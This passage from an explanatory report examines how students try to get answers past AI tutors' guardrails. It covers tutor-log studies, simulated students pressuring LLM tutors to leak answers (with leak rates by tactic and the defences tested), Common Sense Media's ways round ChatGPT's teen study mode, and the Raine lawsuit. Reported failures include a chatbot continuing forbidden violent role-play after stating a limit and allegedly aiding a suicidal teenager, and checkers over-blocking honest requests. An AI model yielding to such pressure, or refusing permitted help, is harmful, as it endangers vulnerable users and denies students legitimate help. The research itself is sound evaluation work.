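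These tests concentrate on difficult cases, so the everyday rate must be much lower. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5 never set off the filters. The rest include both justified and mistaken blocks. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but would still block some harmless uses. Anthropic also reported that its Opus 5 model, released in July, had among the lowest rates of mistaken refusal of any recent model. A student's chance of being refused by mistake therefore depends on the chatbot and the subject, and is probably higher in biology than in history.

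Even a low rate of mistaken refusals can distort a count of attempts to get past refusals, because people make far more permitted requests than forbidden ones. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 permitted requests and 100 forbidden ones. It refuses 1% of the permitted requests and 90% of the forbidden ones, which makes 100 mistaken refusals and 90 justified ones. If two thirds of the users in each group try again, a researcher would count about 127 attempts to get past a refusal, about 67 of which would be for permitted requests.

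A researcher with real logs cannot easily separate the two groups, because each request would have to be checked against the rules that applied to that product on that day, and the operator's instructions are usually hidden. Even deciding whether a reply is a refusal can be hard. The two AI judges that Kireyev used disagreed on this for 11% of the replies that both labelled.

### One refused question and three second messages

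The message a user sends after a refusal can reveal a lot. In an invented example, a student working on a *Hamlet* worksheet asks a general chatbot which characters die by poison and who is to blame. The chatbot says it cannot discuss poisoning. The refusal is a mistake, since the answer is in any summary of the play.

Suppose the student then writes, "Who dies at the end of *Hamlet*, and whose fault is it?" The new message still asks about the worksheet but leaves out the detail that seemed to cause the refusal. A large study would count this as rewording, but the log doesn't show whether the student thought the chatbot had made a mistake or believed they were getting round a real rule.

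Another student might write, "Why won't you answer that? Would you refuse if I asked about *Macbeth*?" This is boundary testing, because the student is asking how the chatbot behaves. The student may be curious, or may have an essay due on both plays and want to know whether the chatbot will help. Curiosity would be more likely if the next message asked about a third play that isn't on the worksheet.

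A third student pastes in a shared prompt from a forum and puts the original question at the end. This is the only one of the three messages that a search for known jailbreak prompts would find. The student may have been more interested in seeing the prompt work than in getting the answer, which a quick search would have found. Or the student may have had the prompt saved in a notes file and found pasting it easier than looking up the play. So this may not be the most determined of the three attempts to get the answer, although it looks like it.

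The student might also send nothing, which is the most likely outcome going by Kireyev's figures. It is also the least informative, since the student could have found a summary, asked a friend or given up on the worksheet.

### Age, intention and the other tab

A complete log shows the order of events, such as whether a jailbreak prompt came before any refusal in that conversation, whether a user repeated a request word for word, or whether a user went back to an ordinary task after the chatbot answered.

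The public logs don't record anyone's age, so a question about *Hamlet* could come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher. Ammari and colleagues knew that their users were undergraduates but deliberately collected no other personal details. A log from one service also doesn't show whether someone went on to look for the content in a search engine, a textbook or another chatbot.

Chat logs also don't record what users intended, and they can give a false impression of it. One participant in *MonitrLLM* sent 16 follow-up prompts and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. The exchange looked productive, and researchers learned only from the participant's note that about a tenth of what the chatbot said was inaccurate. If users wrote a similar note after a refusal, saying what they had wanted and where they went next, researchers could resolve many of the cases that a transcript leaves unclear. Researchers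 who study a course's own chatbot tutor already know that the users are students and which assignment they were working on.

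## What students do when a tutor withholds answers

Pupils were getting answers out of teaching software decades before chatbots existed. In *Gaming the System*, a short history of the research, Baker traces the first report to 1973, when pupils worked through computer lessons on a teletype. Later tutoring programs offered hints on request, and a pupil who kept asking eventually got the answer. Researchers called this "hint abuse", and one high-school student called it "sleazing". Baker wanted a broader and less insulting term, held a contest to find one, and chose "gaming the system". The term means trying to succeed at a task by exploiting regularities in the software instead of thinking through the material.

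Gaming a tutor resembles jailbreaking because the student gets something the designers meant to withhold, but it needs no special text. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues distinguish gaming from cheating because it uses a system's loopholes rather than breaking its rules. By that standard, a student who sends a chatbot tutor the same request ten times is gaming it. Pasting in a jailbreak prompt is closer to cheating, at least where the course rules forbid it.

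### Gaming and learning

In a 2004 study, Baker and colleagues watched 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 use a program that taught them to draw scatterplots. Two observers discreetly watched each pupil in a fixed order, for 20 seconds at a time, and made 563 observations. They counted rapid, systematic wrong answers and rapid requests for help as gaming. Gaming took up 3% of the pupils' time, compared with 11% for off-topic chat, and 17 pupils (24%) were seen gaming at least once. It was the only kind of off-task behaviour with a statistically significant link to lower scores on the test afterwards.

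| Pupils | Number | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed the most | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |
| Never seen gaming, and scored 17% or less before | 24 | 7% | 68% |

The pupils who gamed most knew much less to begin with, so the gap between 44% and 78% exaggerates the effect of gaming. A fairer comparison is with the 24 pupils who started out equally weak and finished at 68%. With only eight pupils on one side, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Only about 17 of the 563 observations (3%) recorded gaming, so the observers can't have seen most of the 17 pupils who gamed do it more than once. However, *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews later research, which has repeatedly linked gaming to lower grades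 and less learning.

Baker and colleagues thought pupils gamed the software because they had stopped believing that effort would help, or because they cared more about finishing than learning. Lack of interest in the subject seemed a less likely reason. Baker recalls that when a teacher told pupils to stop, they typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

The software's design also affects how much students game it. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which features of the program, such as confusing toolbars and abstract hints, accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming. That was more than five times as much as students' own traits, such as their interest in mathematics. Students therefore have a reason to go after the answer when a tutor's hints don't help.

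Students who game a tutor may still be engaged. Zhang and colleagues had ten university students think aloud while they used a chemistry tutor, and found gaming in 39 of 117 short stretches of activity. During those stretches, the students often talked at greater length and were more likely to notice errors, but they planned less and seemed to be reacting to the program's latest response. Ten volunteers with a researcher beside them may behave differently from a class with a deadline, and Baker makes the same point about laboratory studies of gaming.

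Estimates of how many students game the system depend on what researchers count. Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008), in *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, found that 10% to 40% of students did so at least some of the time, across the tutoring systems studied. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites a figure of 94% from 2024, and adds that researchers rarely measure gaming in chatbots. It also mentions a case much closer to jailbreaking, in which students manipulated a language model into printing particular text that was useful to them only because it earned high scores without meeting the marking criteria.

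*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with an unrestricted chatbot learned less than classmates who used a textbook and notes. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the harm, but its users learned no more than those classmates. A student who gets past a tutor's refusal may well lose that protection, although the experiment did not test this.

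### A button that gave the answer

In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) studied an AI tutor with guardrails that students could switch off. They added the tutor, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to one weekly lab in a large introductory programming course in Australasia in late 2024. It explained concepts and syntax but was instructed not to write code. Once students had started a chat, however, a "See Solution" button gave them a full solution with an explanation.

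The lab had three tasks. Students had to write a function that checks whether a number is prime, then find a bug in each of two other functions. Of the 885 students who completed at least one task, half used the button at least once:

| Tasks on which the student used the button | Students | Share | Average in supervised tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 50% | 73 |
| One | 160 | 18% | 72 |
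| Two | 158 | 18% | 73 |
| All three | 122 | 14% | 66 |

The test averages come from three pen-and-paper exams. Students who looked at one or two solutions did as well as those who looked at none, and only those who looked at all three scored lower. The three tasks counted for 0.1% of the course grade and covered one week's material, so looking at their solutions can hardly have caused a seven-point gap. More likely, students who were struggling with the course needed the answers more often. Students in the bottom quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to use the button every time.

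The "See Solution" button provides useful evidence about students' motives. A student who talks a tutor into giving a solution gets both the solution and the satisfaction of beating the tutor, so it is hard to tell which one the student wanted. Here, teachers had told students in class that they were welcome to use every feature, including the button, which gave the answer in one click. A student who only wanted to beat the tutor therefore had no reason to press it.

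Students' use of the button seems to have followed the difficulty of the work, which suggests content-seeking rather than curiosity about what the button would do. On the first task, 39% of students used it, compared with 17% on the second and 38% on the third. Curiosity should have worn off after the first task, so it is unlikely to explain the rise on the third. The second task contained a small error in a loop, while the third required code that handled the edges of a grid. One student reported understanding the first two tasks but not wanting to spend too long on the edges.

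The students' own explanations support this. Afterwards, 839 of them wrote about why they had or hadn't used the button. The most common reasons for using it were being stuck and wanting to check their work. Others were short of time, and some admitted they lacked self-control. One wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy." A few were curious about whether the solution would be correct or how it compared with their own, but not about how the guardrails worked. One researcher sorted the answers, and the paper doesn't report how many students gave each reason.

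The logs are weaker evidence than the students' own explanations that time pressure led them to use the button. Exactly half of the students who started on the last day used it, about the same share as for most other start days. Only the earliest starters differed much, at 35%. Students in the bottom quarter of the class made 52% of their clicks on the last day, but they also made 52% of their code submissions then, so they were doing the lab late in general. The start date is a rough measure of pressure, though, since a student who began on Tuesday may have had only an hour to spare.

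Several features of the lab probably raised use of the button. The first task told students to begin by asking the tutor to write the function, which its guardrails stopped it from doing, and the button then offered a way past the refusal. The tutor also didn't receive the text of the problem unless the student supplied it, whereas the button sent it automatically. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have frustrated students. However, some students avoided the button because it felt like cheating, and others may have got their solutions from ChatGPT or a friend during the week they had for the lab.

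The 50% figure can't be used to estimate how many students would try to get past a real refusal, because pressing a permitted button takes no effort and breaks no rule. If arguing had been the only way to get the solution, some of the 440 students who pressed the button would presumably have given up or carried on with the hints.

### Boundary testing in the PeteChat logs

In another set of logs, the balance of motives seems to be reversed. *Tutor, Not Solver* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes PeteChat, a tutor that Purdue University built on a freely available model from the Llama 3 family. Students on an undergraduate Python course used an early version in autumn 2025. The researchers gave one main label to each of the 142 student messages and 142 chatbot replies in 31 conversations.

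| | Exam preparation | Homework | Mini-project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student messages | 47 | 50 | 45 | 142 |
| Boundary testing | 5 | 11 | 3 | 19 (13.4%) |
| Asking directly for an answer | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 (7.0%) |
| Replies that refused or enforced a limit | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 (5.6%) |
| Replies that gave a direct solution | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 (4.2%) |

Boundary testing was nearly twice as common as asking for answers, and during homework it made up 22.0% of messages. The paper names the two labels, "Boundary Testing / System Probing" and "Direct Answer / Solution Seeking", but doesn't define them or give examples, so these figures don't establish that students were more curious about the chatbot than interested in its answers. A student who asks whether PeteChat is allowed to do question 3 could fit both labels, because they are testing a boundary and also want the question done.

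Li and colleagues take the two labels together as evidence that students "did actively probe for answer-giving behavior", and they read much of the boundary testing as a first step towards an answer. The rise during homework fits this reading, because curiosity about a chatbot has no obvious reason to peak when an assignment is due. But some of the 19 messages could equally have been innocent questions about whether PeteChat could open a file or had information about the deadline.

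The counts are too small to establish that students test boundaries more often during homework. At the rate seen in exam preparation and the mini-project, the 50 homework messages would have included four or five cases of boundary testing instead of 11. One or two persistent students could have produced the extra cases, and the paper doesn't report how many students took part. Two people who labelled a sample of 60 messages agreed well overall, but the sample included the chatbot's replies and would contain only about four cases of boundary testing.

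This version of PeteChat also had no homework guardrails yet, such as an instruction to withhold solutions, but it often gave hints anyway and occasionally refused. The students were therefore using an unfamiliar chatbot with unclear and inconsistent limits, and asking what it would do was a sensible way to start.

Li and colleagues used these logs to argue for the guardrails they then designed. When a question matches a current assignment, the newer PeteChat is supposed to refuse a complete solution and offer hints. If the student persists, it explains the underlying concepts or suggests a visit to office hours. The researchers have not yet published logs from that version. If students tested boundaries less once the limits were clear, that would suggest they had mostly wanted to know the rules, while more testing would suggest they wanted to get past them.

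### Students trained to break into systems

One would expect students learning to hack to be the most likely to attack their tutor. Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, followed 309 students through a 15-week cybersecurity course at Arizona State University in spring 2025. The students broke into practice systems to find hidden text, which they handed in as proof. A tutor built on GPT-4o had access to their latest file and the commands they had typed, and was instructed to guide them with questions instead of giving answers.

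The students sent the tutor 142,526 messages, of which 4,984 (3.5%) asked for a full solution. Tompkins and colleagues saw no systematic attempts to word prompts to get around the tutor's instructions. Students who wanted the solution mostly repeated themselves in frustration. One asked for the commands six times with small variations, until the tutor had revealed enough to solve the challenge. Another debugged a program over 13 messages before asking for the answer.

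This is gaming in the old sense, and the 3.5% figure understates how widespread it was. The average student asked for a full solution about 16 times during the course. The researchers divided conversations of four or more messages into two styles. Students asked for the full solution at least once in 25.8% of "reactive" conversations, where they tended to paste in code and errors and wait for a diagnosis, and in 11.8% of "proactive" ones, where they asked more focused questions. Across both styles, the share was about one in five.

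The absence of jailbreak prompts is striking in such a large group of students well suited to writing them, but the course gave them little reason to. The designers didn't give the tutor the solutions, partly to discourage students from trying to extract them. A student who overcame its instructions would have got only GPT-4o's best guess at a challenge, and many students reported that the tutor was bad at the harder ones. Students who enjoyed hacking could also do it for credit in the 396 assigned challenges. They knew that researchers would read their messages, and the course instructors were among those researchers.

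The method could also have missed rare attempts to get round the guardrails. People read a few thousand of the messages, and an AI model then sorted the whole collection into 16 types, none of which was for such attempts. A request with an invented good purpose might have been counted among the 3,719 requests for code. The researchers would almost certainly have noticed jailbreak prompts if they had been common, but could have missed a few dozen among 142,526 messages.

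Asking repeatedly for an answer doesn't always mean that a student is getting past a guardrail. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) describe a mathematics chatbot they built that responds to pasted homework with guiding questions but gives the solution to a student who keeps asking. They chose not to forbid answers outright, so persistence is within this chatbot's rules. Their second tool checked students' proofs and had the correct answers in its instructions. They did not allow open conversation with it, so that students could not try to get it to reveal those answers.

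Chen and colleagues tested the two tools together in a university course by giving one randomly chosen group access before the other. The first group averaged 99.6% on homework, against 96.6% for the students still waiting, but did no better on exams. Heavier users of the chatbot scored lower on the third midterm, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier marks. But students with less confidence in their ability used the chatbot more, so it may not have caused the lower scores.

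### What universities tell students

Official guidance on AI rarely mentions jailbreaking. In *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI*, Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed guidance collected from 43 universities in 12 countries between June and December 2024. Thirty discussed personal or sensitive information, but only four discussed vulnerabilities and exploits, the category that includes jailbreaking.

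Cornell University warns in its guidance that jailbreaking "could also easily be used to obtain answers to homework assignments". More broadly, it is concerned that students who rely too heavily on AI will be tempted to jailbreak it and then fail to master what they need to know.

Cornell's warning makes more sense for tutors that withhold answers than for ChatGPT, which usually answered homework questions anyway. The other universities may not have overlooked anything important, because a rule against handing in AI-written work already covers solutions that students get by jailbreaking a chatbot. The sample leans towards highly ranked universities with guidance in English, and many of them have probably revised that guidance since.

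### Opening another chatbot

When a course tutor refuses to answer a question, a student can usually paste it into a general chatbot. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) rated 14,637 replies from such a chatbot to 203 students in a university AI course, using a five-level scale of directness. More than 95% of the replies were rated "Explaining" or "Solving". A student who only wants an answer to ordinary coursework can therefore get it faster from a free general chatbot than by using a jailbreak prompt.

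Teachers have seen students go elsewhere for answers. PeteChat's designers interviewed two teaching assistants, who said that heavy use of ChatGPT and similar tools was pushing homework scores above 95% while exam results fell. Students often pasted the teaching assistants' advice into ChatGPT instead of thinking about it.

Among the cybersecurity students, 168 said they had stopped using the tutor or used it less as the course went on. Thirteen mentioned moving to other resources, commonly the course's Discord server or another chatbot. One switched to a newer OpenAI model because the course tutor didn't seem to think hard about problems. Most of the others who gave a reason complained that the tutor was poor at difficult challenges or repeated itself, so refusals were at most part of why they left. Thirteen is likely an undercount, because university rules forbade students to use other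 AI tools and the survey was attached to their course.

A tutor's logs are weaker evidence that students accept its limits when students can switch to another chatbot. Suppose 100 students ask for a solution and the tutor refuses them all. If 80 open ChatGPT, 15 carry on with the hints and five repeat the request, the log shows five students pressing for an answer and 95 who seem to have accepted the refusal. Neither Tompkins and colleagues nor Kapoor and colleagues could check what their students did outside the tutor. The "See Solution" button was partly meant to address this, since students who can get the answer inside the tutor have less reason to leave.

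The few students who stay and try a jailbreak prompt may enjoy beating the tutor, but they may also have practical reasons not to switch to ChatGPT. The cybersecurity tutor already had the student's file and recent commands, which the student would have had to paste into another chatbot. A school may block other chatbots on its computers, or a teacher may require pupils to show their conversation with the tutor. Those pupils could use a jailbreak prompt just to get the homework done.

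For *The StudyChat Dataset*, McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2026) gave students on a university AI course a copy of ChatGPT with no teaching guardrails, hoping they would use it instead of an outside chatbot. Over two semesters, 203 students sent it 16,851 messages. Although students could have asked it to do everything, 48% of the messages were questions about concepts, the assignment or their code, and 26% were requests to write something, including code. Lee and Park apparently drew their replies from the same dataset.

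Only 250 messages (1.5%) were off-topic, meaning greetings, thanks and small talk. No label covered boundary testing, so some could be hidden in other categories, but students evidently rarely played around with a chatbot that did not withhold coursework answers. Students who used it to write their reports and avoid the point of the assignments did worse in exams than the others, while those who asked about concepts or for help with code tended to do better. As with the "See Solution" button, students chose these habits themselves, so weaker students may have been more inclined to let the chatbot write for them.

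## How tutors and teenage accounts hold up in tests

When the cybersecurity tutor in Arizona withheld a solution, most students who wanted it asked again, so their logs can't show how well the tutor would have withstood more inventive attempts. One way to test this is to have a language model play the student, as Zhao, Knežević and Käser did in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026).

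### Simulated students

Zhao and colleagues gave each tutor a maths word problem and its correct answer, and instructed it to offer hints without revealing that answer. The 240 problems, 60 at each of four difficulty levels, came from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school problems. Three of the tutors were general-purpose models that anyone can download: Qwen-7B, Llama-8B and Qwen-32B (the numbers are sizes in billions of parameters). Three others, TutorRL-7B, MathDial-SFT and SocraticLM, had extra training in teaching. A program flagged replies that contained the digits of the answer, and another model then judged whether the tutor had given it away.

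In the first test, the student's messages came from a list that the researchers had written by hand. The leak rate is the share of conversations in which the tutor revealed the final answer, averaged here over the six tutors:

| Kind of pressure | What the simulated student did | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| False context | Invented circumstances that seemed to justify giving the answer | 74% |
| Personal influence | Appealed to trust or a friendly relationship | 67% |
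| Reshaped request | Presented the request so that answering seemed reasonable | 66% |
| Deliberate mistake | Gave a wrong answer to provoke a correction | 64% |
| Direct demand | Insisted on the answer | 50% |
| Emotional pressure | Expressed distress or urgency | 47% |

Models varied widely around the average for direct demands. Llama-8B revealed the answer in 11% of these conversations and Qwen-32B in 6%, while the other four did so in 58% to 80%. Zhao and colleagues describe the two resistant models as the larger ones, but Llama-8B is only slightly larger than Qwen-7B, which revealed the answer 77% of the time, so differences in training are a likelier explanation than size.

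Extra training in teaching didn't help much either. Across all six kinds of pressure, TutorRL-7B leaked in 75% of conversations, the same rate as Qwen-7B, the general model it started from. It did take longer to leak, about eight messages on average instead of five or six.

A fixed list of messages can't react to what the tutor writes, so the researchers next had Qwen-7B play the student and choose each message. At first, the model often followed the tutor's hints and solved the problem, despite instructions to extract the answer from the tutor. With Qwen-32B as the tutor, the simulated student produced the answer itself in 75% of conversations, and the tutor gave it away in only 4%. The researchers then trained the simulated student on example conversations in which a student kept pressing for the answer, after which it stopped solving the problems itself.

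| Tutor | Handwritten messages | Untrained student | Trained student | Trained student, tutor plans first | Trained student, replies checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 40% | 10% | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen-32B | 46% | 4% | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen-7B | 75% | 14% | 82% | 38% | 61% |
| MathDial-SFT | 67% | 40% | 70% | – | – |
| SocraticLM | 64% | 34% | 70% | – | – |
| TutorRL-7B | 75% | 17% | 83% | – | – |

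The same Qwen-32B tutor had leak rates from 4% to 70%, depending on the student it was tested against. A developer who tested it only against the untrained student would have thought it rarely leaked.

The last two columns show the defences. In the first, the tutor had to write out how it would guide the student before composing its reply. In the second, a judge model read each draft, and if the draft gave away the answer, another model rewrote it. Both defences nearly eliminated leaks from Llama-8B and Qwen-32B, but Qwen-7B still leaked often, probably because a weak model also plans and rewrites poorly. The results for the second defence may be somewhat inflated because, as the paper describes it, the same judge checked the drafts and scored the finished conversations, so any leak it missed in a draft would also have been missed in the scoring.

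The trained student also worked outside mathematics. It got the answer from Qwen-7B in 88% of conversations about multiple-choice questions in philosophy, law, economics and health, and in 88% of conversations about programming tasks. When the tutor planned first, these rates fell to 10% and 41%.

The tutors in the tables are small models by current standards, so these figures may not apply to every real class. GPT-5 withheld direct answers far more reliably, although some of its hints nearly gave the solution away. The leak rates matter more to a university that runs a small model on its own computers, as Purdue did with PeteChat, than to one that pays for a leading model.

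The simulated student was also far more persistent than most people. When Qwen-32B leaked the answer to the trained student, it took nearly eleven messages on average, whereas only about one in seven users in Kireyev's logs wrote another message after a refusal. Real students can give up, ask a friend or open another chatbot. The leak rates therefore suggest what a very patient student could get. They also depend on the tutor having the answer in its instructions, which the Arizona designers avoided.

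The leak rates also don't measure whether the tutor was useful. A tutor that replied to every message with "keep trying" would have a leak rate of zero. Zhao and colleagues left evaluating the quality of the hints to later work.

### A second model that checks the tutor

Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, measured both sides of this problem in a tutor for two undergraduate data structures courses at the University of Washington Bothell. The tutor splits the job of withholding answers among several components.

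Before each reply, an ordinary program limits how much help the tutor may give. The eight levels of help range from encouragement, through leading questions, a description of the approach in words, a worked example of a different problem and code with blanks, to the full solution. The program sets the limit from the student's record of mastered topics, allowing more help to students who know less. It never reads what the student types, so no message can raise the limit. The tutor model then drafts a reply, and a detector removes anything that looks like solution code. On risky turns, a second language model compares the draft with the limit and can approve it, send it back for revision or block it.

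The second model doesn't see the student's message either, so a student can manipulate it only through the tutor's draft.

Pisan set four targets and tested the system with scripted students. One student was honest but stuck, one kept demanding code, one tried social pressure, and one tried to override the tutor's instructions. A stronger model reviewed the replies afterwards.

| Target | First run | Second run | Last run |
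|---|---|---|---|
| No solution code reaches the student | – | – | None did |
| At most 5% of replies to honest requests sent back for revision | 43% | 43% | 0% |
| At least 95% of replies within the hint limit | 54% | 96% | 100% |
| No exam passed by trickery | – | – | None was |

The tutor eventually met all four targets. The 54% in the first run was partly a measurement error. The reviewing model had not received the course materials the tutor cited, so it rejected legitimate citations as unsupported. The corrected figure was about 77%.

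At first, the checker sent back more than two in five replies to honest requests, and under its rules it was mostly right to do so. A student who had mastered most topics got a low limit on help, to encourage independent work. When that student pasted in faulty code and asked what was wrong, any useful reply went over the limit. Pisan raised the limit for every message that involved code, so that the tutor could at least describe an approach in words. The tutor also often invented citations to course materials, because its instructions pushed it to cite something.

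When allowed to help more, the tutor sometimes named the exact bug, which the reviewing model counted as giving away the answer. The final rule lets the tutor point to the right area and ask one leading question, but not name the mistake. That may suit a student who has just started looking, but one who has spent an hour on the same loop could find it little better than a refusal.

Limiting how much help a tutor gives makes answers harder to extract but also blocks some honest requests. The same hint can be right for a student who is stuck and too generous for one who wants the answer handed over, and their messages may look alike. A lower limit frustrates the first student, but the second can qualify for a higher one just by pasting in some code. Honest requests are also much more numerous, so even a low error rate adds up, as it does with jailbreak classifiers. At the Arizona tutor's rate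 of 35 requests for full solutions in every 1,000 messages, a checker that wrongly sent back 5% of the replies to other messages would send back about 48.

Those 48 students wouldn't necessarily notice, since they would still get a revised reply. But the aim is to make the tutor the easiest option, and Pisan treats excessive blocking as a failure in itself, arguing that frustrated students will go back to chatbots without guardrails.

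The evidence that the system strikes this balance is thin. The percentages are consistent with about 26 messages per run, including either 7 or 14 honest requests. A tutor that wrongly revised one in ten of its replies to honest requests would still make no mistakes about 23% of the time with 14 requests, and almost half the time with 7. No real students took part in the tests, and the system finally passed with the same scripted students Pisan had used to correct it, so new ones might well expose new faults. "No solution code" means only that the detector recognised none, and by design it misses some forms of solution.

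### Study mode and how to leave it

OpenAI's own tutor, ChatGPT's study mode, withholds answers to homework and gives guiding questions and step-by-step hints instead. Since July 2026, parents have been able to make it the default for a teenager's linked account, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. In August, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and features that ChatGPT applies to accounts that appear to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised reminders that would detect when a teenager was trying to "shortcut an assignment" and redirect them to study mode. It also announced Study Hours, a daily period, set by the teenager or a parent, when study mode is on by default.

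The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested these features by having testers pose as teenagers on accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds, and on a few registered to 19-year-olds. The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half before the launch and half after. For the homework test, they used one account for a 13-year-old, linked to a parent, and one for a 17-year-old, without a linked parent. They gave each account 40 assignments, which were either sets of problems on Pythagoras' theorem or history essays.

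Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that students could get finished work from ChatGPT without a jailbreak prompt. A pop-up asked how the student wanted to proceed and offered "Show me the answer" as one choice. It appeared in 43% of responses to the 13-year-old's account during Study Hours and in 90% of responses to the 17-year-old's account in study mode. Choosing "Show me the answer" usually produced the finished work. A student could also leave Study Hours by deleting, once per chat, a short tag that ChatGPT adds to the message. ChatGPT then completed every assignment.

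With study mode off, the homework reminder appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of them. Students who ignored the pop-up and the shortcuts did get tutoring from study mode.

OpenAI confirmed to Axios that students are meant to be able to leave study mode during Study Hours, and said it had chosen a flexible design after consulting education experts and teenagers (Fried, *Not safe for kids*, 2026). On its help page *ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI describes Study Hours as a way to set when new chats start in study mode, "without blocking access to ChatGPT". Common Sense Media accepts that this description is accurate but thinks most parents would expect more.

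OpenAI has the better case on the wording, since a default can be changed. The reminders are harder to defend. The company promised to redirect teenagers who were cutting corners, but in the test the chatbot gave a reminder and then supplied a finished essay, so none of the testers were redirected. The testers were following a script, though, and a real student might sometimes have acted on the reminder.

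The homework test used only two assignments, but its main result probably holds for others because deleting a tag or pressing a button takes no skill. These shortcuts, like the "See Solution" button in the Australasian programming lab, offer no challenge to anyone who enjoys getting past guardrails.

### Safety refusals on teenage accounts

Safety refusals held up much better. ChatGPT refused all the romantic and sexual role-play prompts in the test, before and after the launch. It generally didn't give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. For its longer conversations, Common Sense Media invented four teenagers, each in a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. In two of the scripts, the teenager reworded refused questions to make them sound innocent. The assessment doesn't report separately how often this worked.

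ChatGPT was less consistent with violent role-play. OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid violent scenes told in the first person, even mild ones. In two published examples, ChatGPT stated a limit but then continued the scene.

Most of the serious failures concerned what ChatGPT did besides refusing. Three child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. The testers sent these from 13-year-olds' accounts:

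| What the reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, about one in four replies offered no resource where the psychiatrists wanted one. On suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies included a resource in both periods, short of the institute's 95% standard. A test that counted only refusals would miss this problem, because it would count a reply as a success if it withheld dangerous information but gave a frightened teenager nobody to call.

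ChatGPT also made the opposite error, supplying a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD when the experts thought none needed one. Teenagers who see a hotline number under every question may stop noticing it, so printing one everywhere is not a full solution. OpenAI has to strike the same kind of balance that Pisan did with hints.

The teenage features may not have caused the drop in hotline referrals. Common Sense Media ran the second round of tests weeks after the first, and OpenAI could have changed the underlying model in between. The institute also did not measure how well its scorers agreed.

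Two other protections, alerts to parents and the switch to a teenage account, rarely activated. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents' accounts and disclosed a crisis in conversations of up to an hour, but no parent's account received an alert. Weeks of wider testing produced only four alerts. On the accounts registered to 19-year-olds, testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days that suggested a much younger user, and eventually stated that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teenage version. A teenager who gives a false birth date at sign-up may therefore avoid these guardrails for at least a week without trying to get past any refusals.

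OpenAI disputes much of this. A spokesperson told Fried that the tests did not reflect how the safeguards work in practice. The company says that linking a parent's account takes several hours and that much of the alert testing took place before linking was complete. Common Sense Media found that some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. It stands by its conclusion but doesn't say how many accounts fell in each group, so it's unclear how much of the result would hold without the recently linked accounts. If even a few fully linked accounts produced no alert after an hour of explicit disclosures, that would still be a serious gap.

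OpenAI says its system for identifying teenagers deliberately looks for several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some weaker protections in the meantime. A seven-day test can't refute that, but it does show that a 13-year-old could spend a week outside the full teenage version. OpenAI also says its own, larger data show hotline information appearing more often for under-18s during the test period. That could be true even if ChatGPT named a hotline less often in reply to these 201 prompts, for instance if more teenagers brought up subjects that lead it to name one.

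None of these objections affects the homework results. ABC News reported in *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, so the institute has no obvious financial reason to be hostile.

Testers of this kind look for failures, so their percentages don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. More than half of the mental-health prompts described a situation that called for a crisis resource, a far higher share than in most teenagers' conversations. ChatGPT missed one in four of those situations, but that figure can't be used to estimate how many teenagers it has let down.

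### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known account of safeguards failing a real teenager comes from a lawsuit that Matthew and Maria Raine filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents.

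According to the complaint, the safeguards failed gradually. Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. When he later wrote about suicide, the chatbot often urged him to seek help, but he learned to get past some of its refusals by presenting his requests differently. The complaint says ChatGPT itself had indicated what kind of request it would answer. It also says OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. In an amended complaint that autumn, the family alleged that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for such conversations before his death.

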